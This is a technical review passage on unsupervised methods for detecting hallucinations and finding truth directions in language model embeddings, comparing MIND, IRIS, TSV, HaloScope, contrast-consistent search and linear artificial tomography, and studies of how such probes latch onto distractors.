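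The choice of filter matters far more than the training, since HaloScope's own pseudo-labels gave 78.64 on TruthfulQA. Training adds little when the labels are close to random, as SelfCheckGPT's results on TyDiQA-GP show. HaloScope's score may still gain more from training than the other three did, because it is two-sided, which a simple boundary can correct.

### Pseudo-labels from Wikipedia

Another way around the problem is to use text for which the right continuation already exists. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called MIND, which cuts a Wikipedia article off just before a randomly chosen name or other entity and has the language model continue the text. MIND labels the continuation "not hallucinated" if it starts with the entity from the article, and "hallucinated" if the entity doesn't appear in its first sentence.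 A small network then learns to predict these labels from the last token's vector in the last layer.

The label comes from the article rather than the embedding, so it contains outside information. Training also has a clearer purpose here than in HaloScope, because the network can check any text, including text that has no article for the labeling rule to compare it with.

To test MIND, Su and colleagues built HELM, a collection of more than 3,300 sentences by six models, and had two people check each sentence. MIND's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.52 with the human labels, depending on the model. The strongest rival overall, a version of SelfCheckGPT, had 0.31 to 0.41 and took about 15 seconds per response, compared with 0.05 seconds for MIND. (The paper also reports an "AUC", but some detectors with almost no correlation have values below 0.3, so it is probably not the AUROC.)

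The detector worked best when its training data came from the model under test. For LLaMA-2-7b-chat, the correlation was 0.49 when the detector was trained on the model's own continuations, 0.38 with its base version's, and 0.24 with OPT's. This supports the argument that a new model needs a new detector, and automatic labels make it possible to retrain without labeling data by hand.

MIND can mislabel a true statement as a hallucination when it differs from the source article. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) gives an example in which the model continues a sentence about Marie Curie by stating that she was the first woman to win a Davy Medal. This is true, but the article continues with something else, so MIND labels it a hallucination. Such errors should be most common where many true continuations are possible, so the network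 may partly learn to recognize open-ended sentences.

When Srey and colleagues tested MIND, it reached about 70% accuracy on held-out labels of the kind it trains on, but averaged only 51% to 54% on three other collections. This test was harsh because they used LLaMA-3.1-8b to read statements written by people or other models, and MIND's own experiments had already shown that it does worse on a different model's text. The version of MIND in the benchmark by Li and colleagues trains on true labels, so its results don't measure the original method.

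### Pseudo-labels from the model's own checks

Srey and colleagues propose IRIS, which prompts the model to reason step by step about whether a statement is true. It then asks the model for the probability that the statement is correct and uses this number, say 0.9, as a soft pseudo-label. The classifier's input is the last token's vector from the model's written reasoning, not from the statement.

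IRIS also guards against wrong labels during training. It replaces each pseudo-label ỹ with

t = βỹ + (1 − β)ŷ,

where ŷ is the classifier's current prediction. If β = 0.8, ỹ = 0.9 and ŷ = 0.2, the target becomes 0.76, so a classifier that has found a consistent pattern is under less pressure to match labels that contradict it. A second term in the loss penalizes confident predictions that disagree with the target.

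The table gives accuracies with LLaMA-3.1-8b on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, on ChatGPT's answers in HaluEval2, and on HELM. SAR is an uncertainty measure that queries the model ten times and gives less weight to unimportant words.

| Method | True and false statements | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict after reasoning | 87.54 | 60.77 | 62.12 |
| SAR with a cut-off at the median | 59.86 | 65.98 | 58.66 |
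| IRIS with labels from SAR | 73.88 | 74.38 | 66.10 |
| IRIS with labels from stated confidence | 90.38 | 70.57 | 68.43 |
| The same embeddings with true labels | 91.25 | 76.74 | 77.80 |

The trained classifier scored 7 to 14 points higher than SAR, a larger gain than any filter produced in the HaloScope experiments. But the classifier also used better embeddings, and the median cut-off puts SAR at a disadvantage because it labels half of all statements false. High accuracy can also be misleading. On HaluEval2's open-domain questions, both versions of IRIS and the classifier trained on true labels scored exactly 93.22%, which suggests that each put every answer in the same class.

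Comparing IRIS with the stated confidence itself, cut off at 0.5, is a closer parallel to HaloScope's puzzle. IRIS was more accurate at every model size that Srey and colleagues tried, and by 12 points for the smallest model, with half a billion weights. They explain that a small model's stated confidence is unreliable, but its hidden states still contain usable information. So a classifier can do better than its pseudo-labels when they come from a noisy source other than the classifier's own input.

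The quality of the labels still limits the result. IRIS came within a point of the classifier trained on true labels on the simple statements, but was 6 points behind on HaluEval2 and 9 on HELM. It may do even worse on a model's own answers, because the misconception that produced a false answer can also lead the model to judge it true. The experiments didn't test this, since LLaMA-3.1-8b only checked text it hadn't written.

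### Pseudo-labels from a few real labels

The Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), described earlier, starts with a few labeled answers, and these labels identify the false group from the outset. After the first round of training, TSV gives every unlabeled answer a probability of being hallucinated. Park and colleagues turn these probabilities into pseudo-labels with optimal transport, a method for finding the best overall match between two distributions. Here it matches answers to the two classes, requiring the overall share of hallucinations to equal the share among the labeled examples.

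For each answer, the solution has the form

q_hal / q_true = c × (p_hal / p_true)²⁰,

where p is the detector's probability, q is the pseudo-label and c is a constant that makes the shares come out right. The high power pushes almost every q close to 0 or 1. With two classes, the procedure therefore amounts to moving a cut-off until the right share of answers lies above it. If four answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2 and the required share is a quarter, only the first gets the label "hallucinated", although three are above 0.5.

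So optimal transport serves the same purpose as HaloScope's threshold T, but it estimates the hallucination rate from the labeled examples. With 32 examples and a true rate of 30%, that estimate has a standard error of 8 percentage points. TSV then keeps only the answers whose pseudo-labels agree best with the detector's probabilities. In the example, it would drop the answer with probability 0.6 first, because that answer's label disagrees most with its probability.

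Park and colleagues varied the number of answers they kept, using LLaMA-3.1-8b:

| Pseudo-labeled answers added | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, correct pseudo-labels (%) | 100 | 98.4 | 95.3 | 89.8 | 81.8 |
| TruthfulQA, AUROC | 83.5 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| TriviaQA, correct pseudo-labels (%) | 100 | 91.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| TriviaQA, AUROC | 78.3 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 81.0 |

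The accuracy of the pseudo-labels doesn't predict the detector's performance very well. On TruthfulQA, the detector did as well when 18% of them were wrong as when 5% were. On TriviaQA, adding 32 answers that were all labeled correctly gave a lower AUROC than adding none (80.8), perhaps because the detector learns least from the answers it is most confident about.

Once the first round of training has fixed the detector and the cut-off, TSV's pseudo-labels also depend only on the embeddings. They still raised the AUROC by 3 to 5 points with the standard 128 answers, so such labels can be useful. But unlike HaloScope, TSV keeps real labels in the training set, and its training changes the embeddings.

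Park and colleagues also compared TSV with HaloScope on Qwen-2.5-7b. TSV did better on every dataset, as it had with LLaMA:

| Detector, with Qwen-2.5-7b | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 81.3 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 65.7 |
| TSV | 87.3 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 73.8 |

TSV leads by 5 to 8 points with Qwen and by 8 to 14 with LLaMA. The few labeled answers alone gave TSV more than half of its lead with LLaMA, so better pseudo-labels are not the main reason for the lead, at least with that model.

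## How does contrast-consistent search find a truth direction without labels?

HaloScope looks for truth in the variation among a model's answers, but much of that variation comes from topic, length and wording. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an older method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which removes most of this unwanted variation before it looks for a direction. CCS gives the model two opposite answers to the same question. Exactly one of them is true, so a direction that tracks truth should put them on opposite sides.

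### Building and normalizing the pairs

CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". These two texts form a contrast pair. CCS runs the model on each text and records the last token's vector, without asking the model to choose between them. CCS can use any task with two mutually exclusive answers, such as classifying a film review as "positive" or "negative".

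The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, CCS computes one average for all the "Yes" texts and another for all the "No" texts, and subtracts each from its own group:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here φ(x⁺) is the embedding of the "Yes" text, φ(x⁻) is the embedding of the "No" text, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are their respective averages. Burns and colleagues also rescale the embeddings, but say that this matters less.

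In a made-up example, an embedding has three numbers, which record the answer word, the topic and the truth:

| Text | Embedding | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, 3, −1) | (0, 3, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, −3, −1) | (0, −3, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−5, −3, 1) | (0, −3, 1) |

The averages are (5, 0, 0) and (−5, 0, 0), so subtracting them removes the effect of the answer word and leaves the effect of truth. This works because "Yes" is right for one question and wrong for the other. If "Yes" were right every time, truth would be constant within each group, and normalization would remove it too.

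### What each part of the loss prevents

CCS then fits a linear probe, p = σ(θᵀφ̃ + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe's output should behave like the probability that a text is true. If p⁺ is its output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The part on the left measures consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The part on the right measures confidence and is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Here is the loss for several possible outputs on the pair about cats:

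| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Contrast-consistent search minimizes the sum of the consistency and confidence losses to rule out two trivial solutions. A probe could minimize the consistency loss alone by outputting 0.5 for every text, or the confidence loss alone by classifying every text as false.

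To answer the question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is right, ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻). This gives 0.9 for the top row and 0.1 for the bottom row.

These two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss can't be used to tell which is correct. When the probabilities don't add up to 1, reversing the probe can change the loss slightly. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.05, while the reversed outputs, 0.1 and 0.8, give 0.02. The second loss is lower only because the reversed probabilities are lower overall, regardless of which answer is true.

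CCS therefore needs other information to tell which of its two groups is the true one, just as HaloScope does. Burns and colleagues computed the test accuracy for both assignments and kept the higher figure, which uses the test labels to make one binary choice. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If CCS puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group containing these joined statements should then be the false one. This assumes that the model represents the truth of joined statements in the same way as that of single statements, and Burns and colleagues present the method only as possible in principle.

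### The original results

The 2022 experiments used RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0, all small models by current standards. The ten datasets were for tasks including sentiment and topic classification, story completion and yes-or-no questions. Burns and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with equal numbers of each label, and trained the probe on 60% of them. They repeated the training from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

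CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for a method that picks the answer the model considers more probable, after correcting for any general preference between the two answers. Both averages leave out T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. A supervised probe got 83.7%, so the embeddings allow much higher accuracy than CCS achieved.

CCS gained 4 points on average, but the results differed greatly between models. It gained 12.7 points with T5 and lost 2.2 with RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain would be less than 2 points.

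A better argument for CCS is that it can be right when the model's output is wrong. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question. With UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They had hoped that the model would imitate the wrong answers, but a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have just confused the model.

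### The top component of the differences

Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which is the closest relative of HaloScope in their paper. It subtracts one normalized embedding in each pair from the other,

dᵢ = φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻),

and finds the top principal component of these differences. A pair with a positive projection goes in one group, and a pair with a negative projection goes in the other.

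In the example above, the differences are (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2). Topic cancels out, so the top component is the truth axis. HaloScope's factorization of the four original embeddings would rank the answer word first, topic second and truth last. Even after the separate normalization, it would rank topic first.

The top component reached an average accuracy of 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS, without using the loss. A third method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters, reached 70.2%.

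In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, Emmons (2023) argues from these results that the pairs account for almost all of CCS's accuracy. Other researchers had usually explained CCS by its consistency loss and hardly mentioned the pairs. Emmons uses slightly lower figures, 69.2% for the top component and 69.8% for the other method, which are 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy.

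These percentages slightly overstate how similar the methods are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Measured from that baseline, the top component achieves 91% of CCS's gain using Emmons's figures, or 95% if its accuracy is taken as 70.1%. In both cases, most of the performance remains without the CCS loss.

Emmons also shows why the two methods should behave alike. Let a and b be the projections of the "Yes" and "No" embeddings onto some direction. Both average zero after normalization, so the variance of their difference is

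Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab].

The squared terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the variance when the projections have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Searching for the direction of greatest variance therefore rewards both properties, although the method doesn't explicitly require either.

For the small gap that remains, Emmons suggests that CCS may benefit from its learned offset b, which the simpler methods lack. But the offset can't affect an answer directly. As Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out, CCS answers "Yes" exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, which is the same as

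θᵀ(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0.

The offset cancels out, so it can matter only by changing which direction θ training finds. The inequality also shows that CCS, like the top component, uses only the difference within a pair to answer a question.

### Further tests of the loss

Fry and colleagues compared several ways to choose a direction, using five datasets. The table gives average accuracies, with the two halves of UnifiedQA listed separately:

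| Model | CCS | Top component | Random directions | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 68.6 | 73.8 | 63.6 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 83.1 | 75.3 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 71.1 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 86.7 |

The top component did better than CCS in three of the four rows, which supports Emmons. The accuracy of the random directions supports him even more. The accuracies of a direction and its opposite add up to 100%, so random directions should average 50% if their orientation is fixed in advance. The average of 63.9% suggests that Fry and colleagues gave these directions the better of the two orientations too. It also suggests that truth accounts for so much of the variation within pairs that even a random direction often captures some of that variation. CCS was only 7 points better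 than the random average, so comparing it with 50% exaggerates what the search contributes.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the CCS loss in turn and tested the probes at layer 16 of LLaMA-2-7b. On five datasets where CCS normally works well, accuracy was 81% to 100% without the consistency loss, but only 60% to 70% without the confidence loss. Accuracy didn't recover when they used other means to stop the probe from giving 0.5 for everything, so the confidence loss must do more than block that solution.

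Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions of high variance, because a probe can give confident answers only if the embeddings are spread out along its direction. When they trained with the confidence loss alone on film reviews, the average cosine between the probe and the first principal component was above 0.5. So CCS, like HaloScope, favours directions of large variation to some extent, although it looks for them in contrast pairs.

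This preference can mislead the simpler method. Schouten and Bloem took embeddings either from the answer word or from the full stop after it. With the answer word, the top component of the differences did about as well as CCS on most datasets. With the full stop, it failed on three datasets where another component worked:

| Dataset, at the full stop | Top component | A later component | CCS (median of 30 runs) |
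|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56 | 94 (fourth) | 92 |
| Cities | 51 | 97 (second) | 98 |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | 92 (second) | 93 |

Subtracting one member of a pair from the other removes only what they share. Suppose the projections of both members onto some direction have variance V and correlation ρ. The variance of their difference is then 2V(1 − ρ), which gives three simple cases:

| Behaviour within pairs | ρ | Variance of the difference | After subtracting 2V |
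|---|---|---|---|
| Both members have the same value | 1 | 0 | −2V |
| The members vary independently | 0 | 2V | 0 |
| The members have opposite values | −1 | 4V | 2V |

Subtracting one member of each pair from the other does not remove a feature that varies independently within pairs. If that feature has more than twice the variance of truth, it ranks above truth by variance in the differences, even when truth reverses perfectly within every pair.

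Schouten and Bloem solve this problem by looking for the direction whose variance increases most when they replace the original embeddings with the differences. Independent features then don't affect the result, however much they vary. Like the top component, this method has an exact solution and doesn't depend on a random starting point. It reached 93%, 99% and 93% on the three datasets in the table (last column).

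Emmons is right about the averages, but the top component can fail completely on data where CCS succeeds. The pairs seem necessary, and consistency seems to protect against features that the pairs don't cancel. Neither guarantees that the remaining feature is truth, since opposite answers can also differ in sentiment, for example.

### Linear artificial tomography

Another method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), made the top component of paired differences better known. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) use LAT in *Representation Engineering* to find directions for concepts such as truthfulness, morality and emotion.

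LAT first puts each text into a template about the concept. For truthfulness, the template contains an instruction to consider the amount of truthfulness in the text, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness is". LAT records the vector of the last token, just before the model would complete that sentence. It then pairs the vectors, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences. A new text's truthfulness score is the projection of its vector onto this component. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough.

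The template may help by prompting the model to evaluate the text at that point. CCS can work only if the model evaluates whether its input is true, and Burns and colleagues name the lack of any guarantee that it does so as a limitation of the method.

LAT's pairs don't have to be opposite answers to one question, although Zou and colleagues say that differencing helps most when the texts are similar in everything but the concept. If the pairs are random, differencing doesn't help. The two members then vary independently, so the covariance of the differences is 2C, where C is the covariance of the original vectors. Doubling a matrix doesn't change its leading direction, so with enough data LAT would find the same direction as HaloScope's factorization of the same vectors.

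Zou and colleagues tested LAT on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where the model has to find the one correct answer. They used three sets of training texts: 50 science questions with answers, five examples that a model wrote, and six standard example questions, each with an added false answer. The table gives the accuracy of the LLaMA-2 chat models:

| Model size | Most probable answer | Asking the model to rate each answer | LAT, lowest and highest of three |
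|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

LAT did far better than choosing the most probable answer, and usually better than asking the model to rate the answers. Zou and colleagues say that LAT also beat CCS by a wide margin with DeBERTa on common benchmarks. These accuracies can't be compared with HaloScope's AUROCs, because choosing among written answers to one question is a different task from ranking a model's own answers to different questions.

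LAT finds the direction without labels, but it uses a few labeled examples (25 for the science questions) to choose the layer and the sign. Unlike HaloScope, LAT keeps the sign of the projection, so it doesn't have to assume that false answers are the minority or lie farther out.

Du and colleagues say HaloScope improves on LAT by allowing several directions instead of one and by training a classifier instead of using the projection directly. Their experiments with direct projection and with the number of directions, k, support both choices within HaloScope, but they did not test LAT. They don't discuss the larger difference between the methods, which is whether the input consists of matched pairs.

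### What HaloScope gives up and what it gains

Pairing could help in the earlier example, where a nuisance direction with a variance of 3 came ahead of truth (with a gap of 2, a within-group variance of 1 and π = 0.3). In the paired version, the model reads each answer twice, once followed by "This is correct" and once by "This is incorrect". If both texts have the same gap and variances as before, and their random variation along the truth direction is independent, the difference between them has a variance along that direction of 2 from random variation and 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 3.36 from truth, or 5.36 in total. Along the nuisance direction, the difference has a variance of 6(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two texts' values in that direction. Truth comes first whenever ρ is above about 0.11, and ρ is close to 1 for a topic that both texts share.

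In this example, the signed difference would have an AUROC of 0.98, compared with at most 0.92 for a single embedding, because the model evaluates the same answer twice. HaloScope's squared score with the first direction alone would have an AUROC of 0.50.

HaloScope doesn't need contrast pairs because it works on answers as the model wrote them. Checking an answer therefore takes one forward pass instead of two. HaloScope also applies directly to free-form text, where the right pair is often unclear. For example, "Buzz Aldrin" is not the opposite of "Neil Armstrong", because both can be wrong answers to the same question, such as who wrote *Hamlet*.

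Two sampled answers to one question don't form a contrast pair. If 30% of answers are false and the two answers are independent, exactly one is true in only 42% of cases. In the other 58%, the consistency loss pushes the probe towards the wrong result.

### How did the two methods compare?

Du and colleagues tested CCS in two forms. The ordinary version trained on answers written by people. The modified version trained on the same model generations as HaloScope. These are the AUROCs from their main experiments:

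| Model and detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b, CCS | 61.27 | 60.73 | 50.22 | 75.49 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, CCS on generations | 67.95 | 63.61 | 51.32 | 80.38 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, HaloScope | 78.64 | 77.40 | 76.42 | 94.04 |
| OPT-6.7b, CCS | 60.27 | 51.11 | 53.09 | 65.73 |
| OPT-6.7b, CCS on generations | 63.91 | 53.89 | 57.95 | 64.62 |
| OPT-6.7b, HaloScope | 73.17 | 72.36 | 77.64 | 80.98 |

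HaloScope outperformed the better version of CCS by 9 to 25 points, more than chance could plausibly explain. Training CCS on generations improved its results in seven of the eight comparisons. Du and colleagues conclude that generations represent a model's output better than human-written text does.

That is plausible, but the evidence on TruthfulQA is weak. The gain there was 6.7 points with LLaMA in the main experiment, but 1.5 on the second random split and 1.1 with ROUGE-L labels. The corresponding gains on TyDiQA-GP were more consistent, at 4.9, 2.6 and 5.7 points.

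### Was it a fair test for contrast-consistent search?

CCS needs two opposite texts for each question, but HaloScope's unlabeled collection has one answer per question. The biggest uncertainty is how the researchers built the pairs. The paper includes the prompts and settings for several other detectors, but it doesn't include the method for turning a generation into a contrast pair or for scoring a test answer with CCS.

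CCS would lose its main advantage if it scored each answer from a single embedding, because the topic and wording shared by the two texts in a pair would stay in the score. Fry and colleagues show an example with a T5 model in which the probe's boundary does not cleanly separate true texts from false ones. CCS can still give good answers in such a case because it needs only the difference within each pair.

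The choice of layer may also have put CCS at a disadvantage. Du and colleagues tuned HaloScope's layer on the validation answers but ran the competing methods with their default settings. By default, CCS uses the last layer, although Burns and colleagues got better results from middle layers with T5 and UnifiedQA.

Better tuning alone may not close the gap between CCS and HaloScope, since HaloScope still performed much better when Du and colleagues used the same validation answers to tune a classifier trained on CCS pseudo-labels. This result doesn't show whether better contrast pairs would help.

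Burns and colleagues also balanced the labels in their original experiments so that each answer was right equally often, but a model's own answers can be mostly true or mostly false. According to *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, an imbalance in the training data can make CCS and other contrast-pair methods fail.

Normalization explains how this can happen. If true statements lie at 1 and false ones at −1 on the truth axis, and "Yes" is right in a fraction q of the pairs, the differences have a variance of 16q(1 − q) along that axis. This is 4 when q is 0.5 but only 1.44 when q is 0.9, so another feature can more easily have the largest variance. Zero also becomes a poor cut-off. At q = 0.9, normalization moves the two possible differences from 2 and −2 to 0.4 and −3.6, so a little noise is enough to misclassify many "Yes" cases as "No".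 The shifted cut-off does not affect AUROC, but AUROC does fall if the method finds the wrong direction.

The test may have favored CCS in one respect. All 16 of its scores in the main table are above 50, although its loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Random orientations would have put about half of the scores below 50. Du and colleagues probably used labels to choose the better orientation, as the original evaluation did. They apparently didn't do this for some of the other detectors, such as EigenScore, which have scores as low as 42.

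HaloScope clearly did better than the versions of CCS that Du and colleagues ran on free-form answers. But it's unclear whether CCS had proper pairs, so the comparison can't show that the direction of greatest variance is a better guide to truth than consistency within pairs. A better test would append opposite verdicts to each generation, score the difference between the two embeddings, and use the same 100 labeled answers to choose the layer and orientation for both methods. Also testing the top component of the differences would show how much pairing helps when both methods look only for variance.

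## What do unsupervised directions pick up besides truth?

A direction can score well on a benchmark by tracking truth or by tracking something else that correlates with truth in that dataset. To tell these apart, several research groups have added a known distraction to the text and checked whether an unsupervised method finds the distraction or truth. Nearly all of these experiments use contrast pairs rather than single answers, as HaloScope does, but the top component of paired differences is close enough to HaloScope's factorization for the results to be relevant.

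### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the consistency loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss used in contrast-consistent search (CCS) does not single out truth. Take any rule h that assigns each question q a 1 or a 0, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe with the outputs

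p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the consistency and confidence losses are both zero. The probe's answer to the question is ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) = h(q), which is just the letter count. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, and all reach the lowest possible loss.

A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Choose any set of questions and replace p with 1 − p for both texts in each pair. The answers to those questions flip, but the loss stays the same. (This needs a symmetric version of the confidence loss.)

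The theorems allow the probe to output anything, but a real linear probe can only use directions that exist in the embeddings, and a model probably has no direction for whether the number of letters is even. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't show which probe training will find. The proofs do rule out the argument that a probe with a low loss must be tracking truth, so experiments are needed to test whether it does.

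### Random words and Alice's opinion

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on film reviews. Each contrast pair contained the same review twice, once followed by the verdict "positive" and once by "negative", so the "truth" to find was whether the verdict matched the review. They added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half.

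Without the extra words, CCS and the top component of the differences both classified the reviews well. With them, both fell to about 50% accuracy, which is chance. The top component separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. A supervised probe still worked, so the embeddings still contained information about sentiment.

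This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and subtracting one from the other should cancel it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by features that combine the inserted word with the verdict. Here is a simplified example. Suppose the verdict moves the embedding by 3 in either direction when the text ends in "Banana", but only by 1 when it ends in "Shed":

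| Ending | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | Difference after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Shed | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The average is 2 for the positive texts and −2 for the negative ones. Subtracting these averages leaves 1 and −1 for a Banana pair, and −1 and 1 for a Shed pair. The inserted word now has opposite values within each pair, as truth does, and the word becomes the top component if truth causes smaller differences than the word does.

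The inserted word didn't always determine the top component. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test with a topic classification task, the top component still followed the right answer, and the second followed the inserted word. T5-FLAN-XXL, which has additional training to follow instructions, was also more resistant to the distraction. The test design also favors the inserted word, because an even split between two words produces more variance than any other split, and features of real text rarely divide a dataset so evenly.

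In the second, more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and stated her opinion of the review. Farquhar and colleagues chose that opinion at random. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though for T5-FLAN-XXL the prompt had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similar result. The direction may represent Alice's beliefs, or it may just record whether the same sentiment word appears twice, but it fails as a truth detector in either case.

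An opinion is harder to exclude than a random word. If Alice thinks the review is positive, only the text ending in "positive" agrees with her. Exactly one text in every pair therefore agrees with Alice, just as exactly one is true. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem even if they add further consistency requirements, because a capable model can represent many people's beliefs, which are also fairly consistent.

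In a third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, by showing her giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new company texts, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer, but the top component did not.

Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the third result with three smaller models. With Mistral-7B, the top component was right on every company text, although the model's own accuracy on those texts had fallen from 96% to 39%. The direction gave the right answer where the model's output was wrong, as the designers of these methods had hoped. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the 7-billion-weight model doesn't represent Alice's implied opinion as clearly as Chinchilla does. If so, the problem could get worse with larger models.

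### Removing the distraction first

Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalization, a small change to the usual procedure. The method averages the two embeddings in each pair, groups these averages with a clustering algorithm, and normalizes each group separately. In the example above, the Banana pairs and the Shed pairs would form two clusters. The averages for the Banana cluster are 3 and −3, and those for the Shed cluster are 1 and −1, so subtracting them leaves zero everywhere on this axis.

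Clustering the average of each pair preserves the truth signal. If truth moves one text in a pair by +1 and the other by −1, the average is the same whichever answer is right, so the clusters can't depend on which one is. In principle, the method also removes the effect of Alice's stated opinion. The average of a pair contains her opinion, so clustering can separate the reviews she calls positive from the rest. Among those reviews, the "positive" text always agrees with her, and normalizing within that cluster removes the agreement.

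The table gives accuracies for Mistral-7B on film reviews with a distraction in the prompt:

| Distraction and method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words, top component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Stated opinion, CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Stated opinion, top component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

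Cluster normalization closed 59% to 72% of the gap to the supervised probe in the first three rows, but only 6% in the last. Laurito and colleagues don't explain why the top component gained so little there. The distraction had hurt it less, but at 0.68 it still had plenty of room to improve. The method usually helped with five other models too, with smaller gains for stated opinions than for random words, but on Phi-2 it made the results with stated opinions worse.

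Cluster normalization also doesn't help when the wording of the prompt changes how prominent truth is. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to evaluate common claims, many of them misconceptions. First telling the model to take each claim literally and not to fall for myths raised the accuracy of the top component from 0.66 to 0.79, with or without cluster normalization. A supervised probe scored 0.81 with both prompts, so the embeddings contained about the same amount of information about truth, but only one prompt made truth the leading direction. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar effect with Chinchilla on TruthfulQA.

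HaloScope can't use cluster normalization as it stands, because it has no pairs to average. If it clustered the answers, one cluster might contain mostly false answers and another mostly true ones, and normalizing them separately would erase the difference that the method relies on. It could instead cluster the questions, using embeddings from before the answer begins. This would remove much of the variation due to topic, but also any useful information about which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

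### Distractions in more realistic data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods and distractions, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the methods had to tell correct from incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. They modified one of the two solutions to each problem, chosen at random. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with the modified solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of verb tense by less than 2. Some irrelevant features therefore have little effect, and the size of the effect seems to depend on how prominent the feature is in the embeddings.

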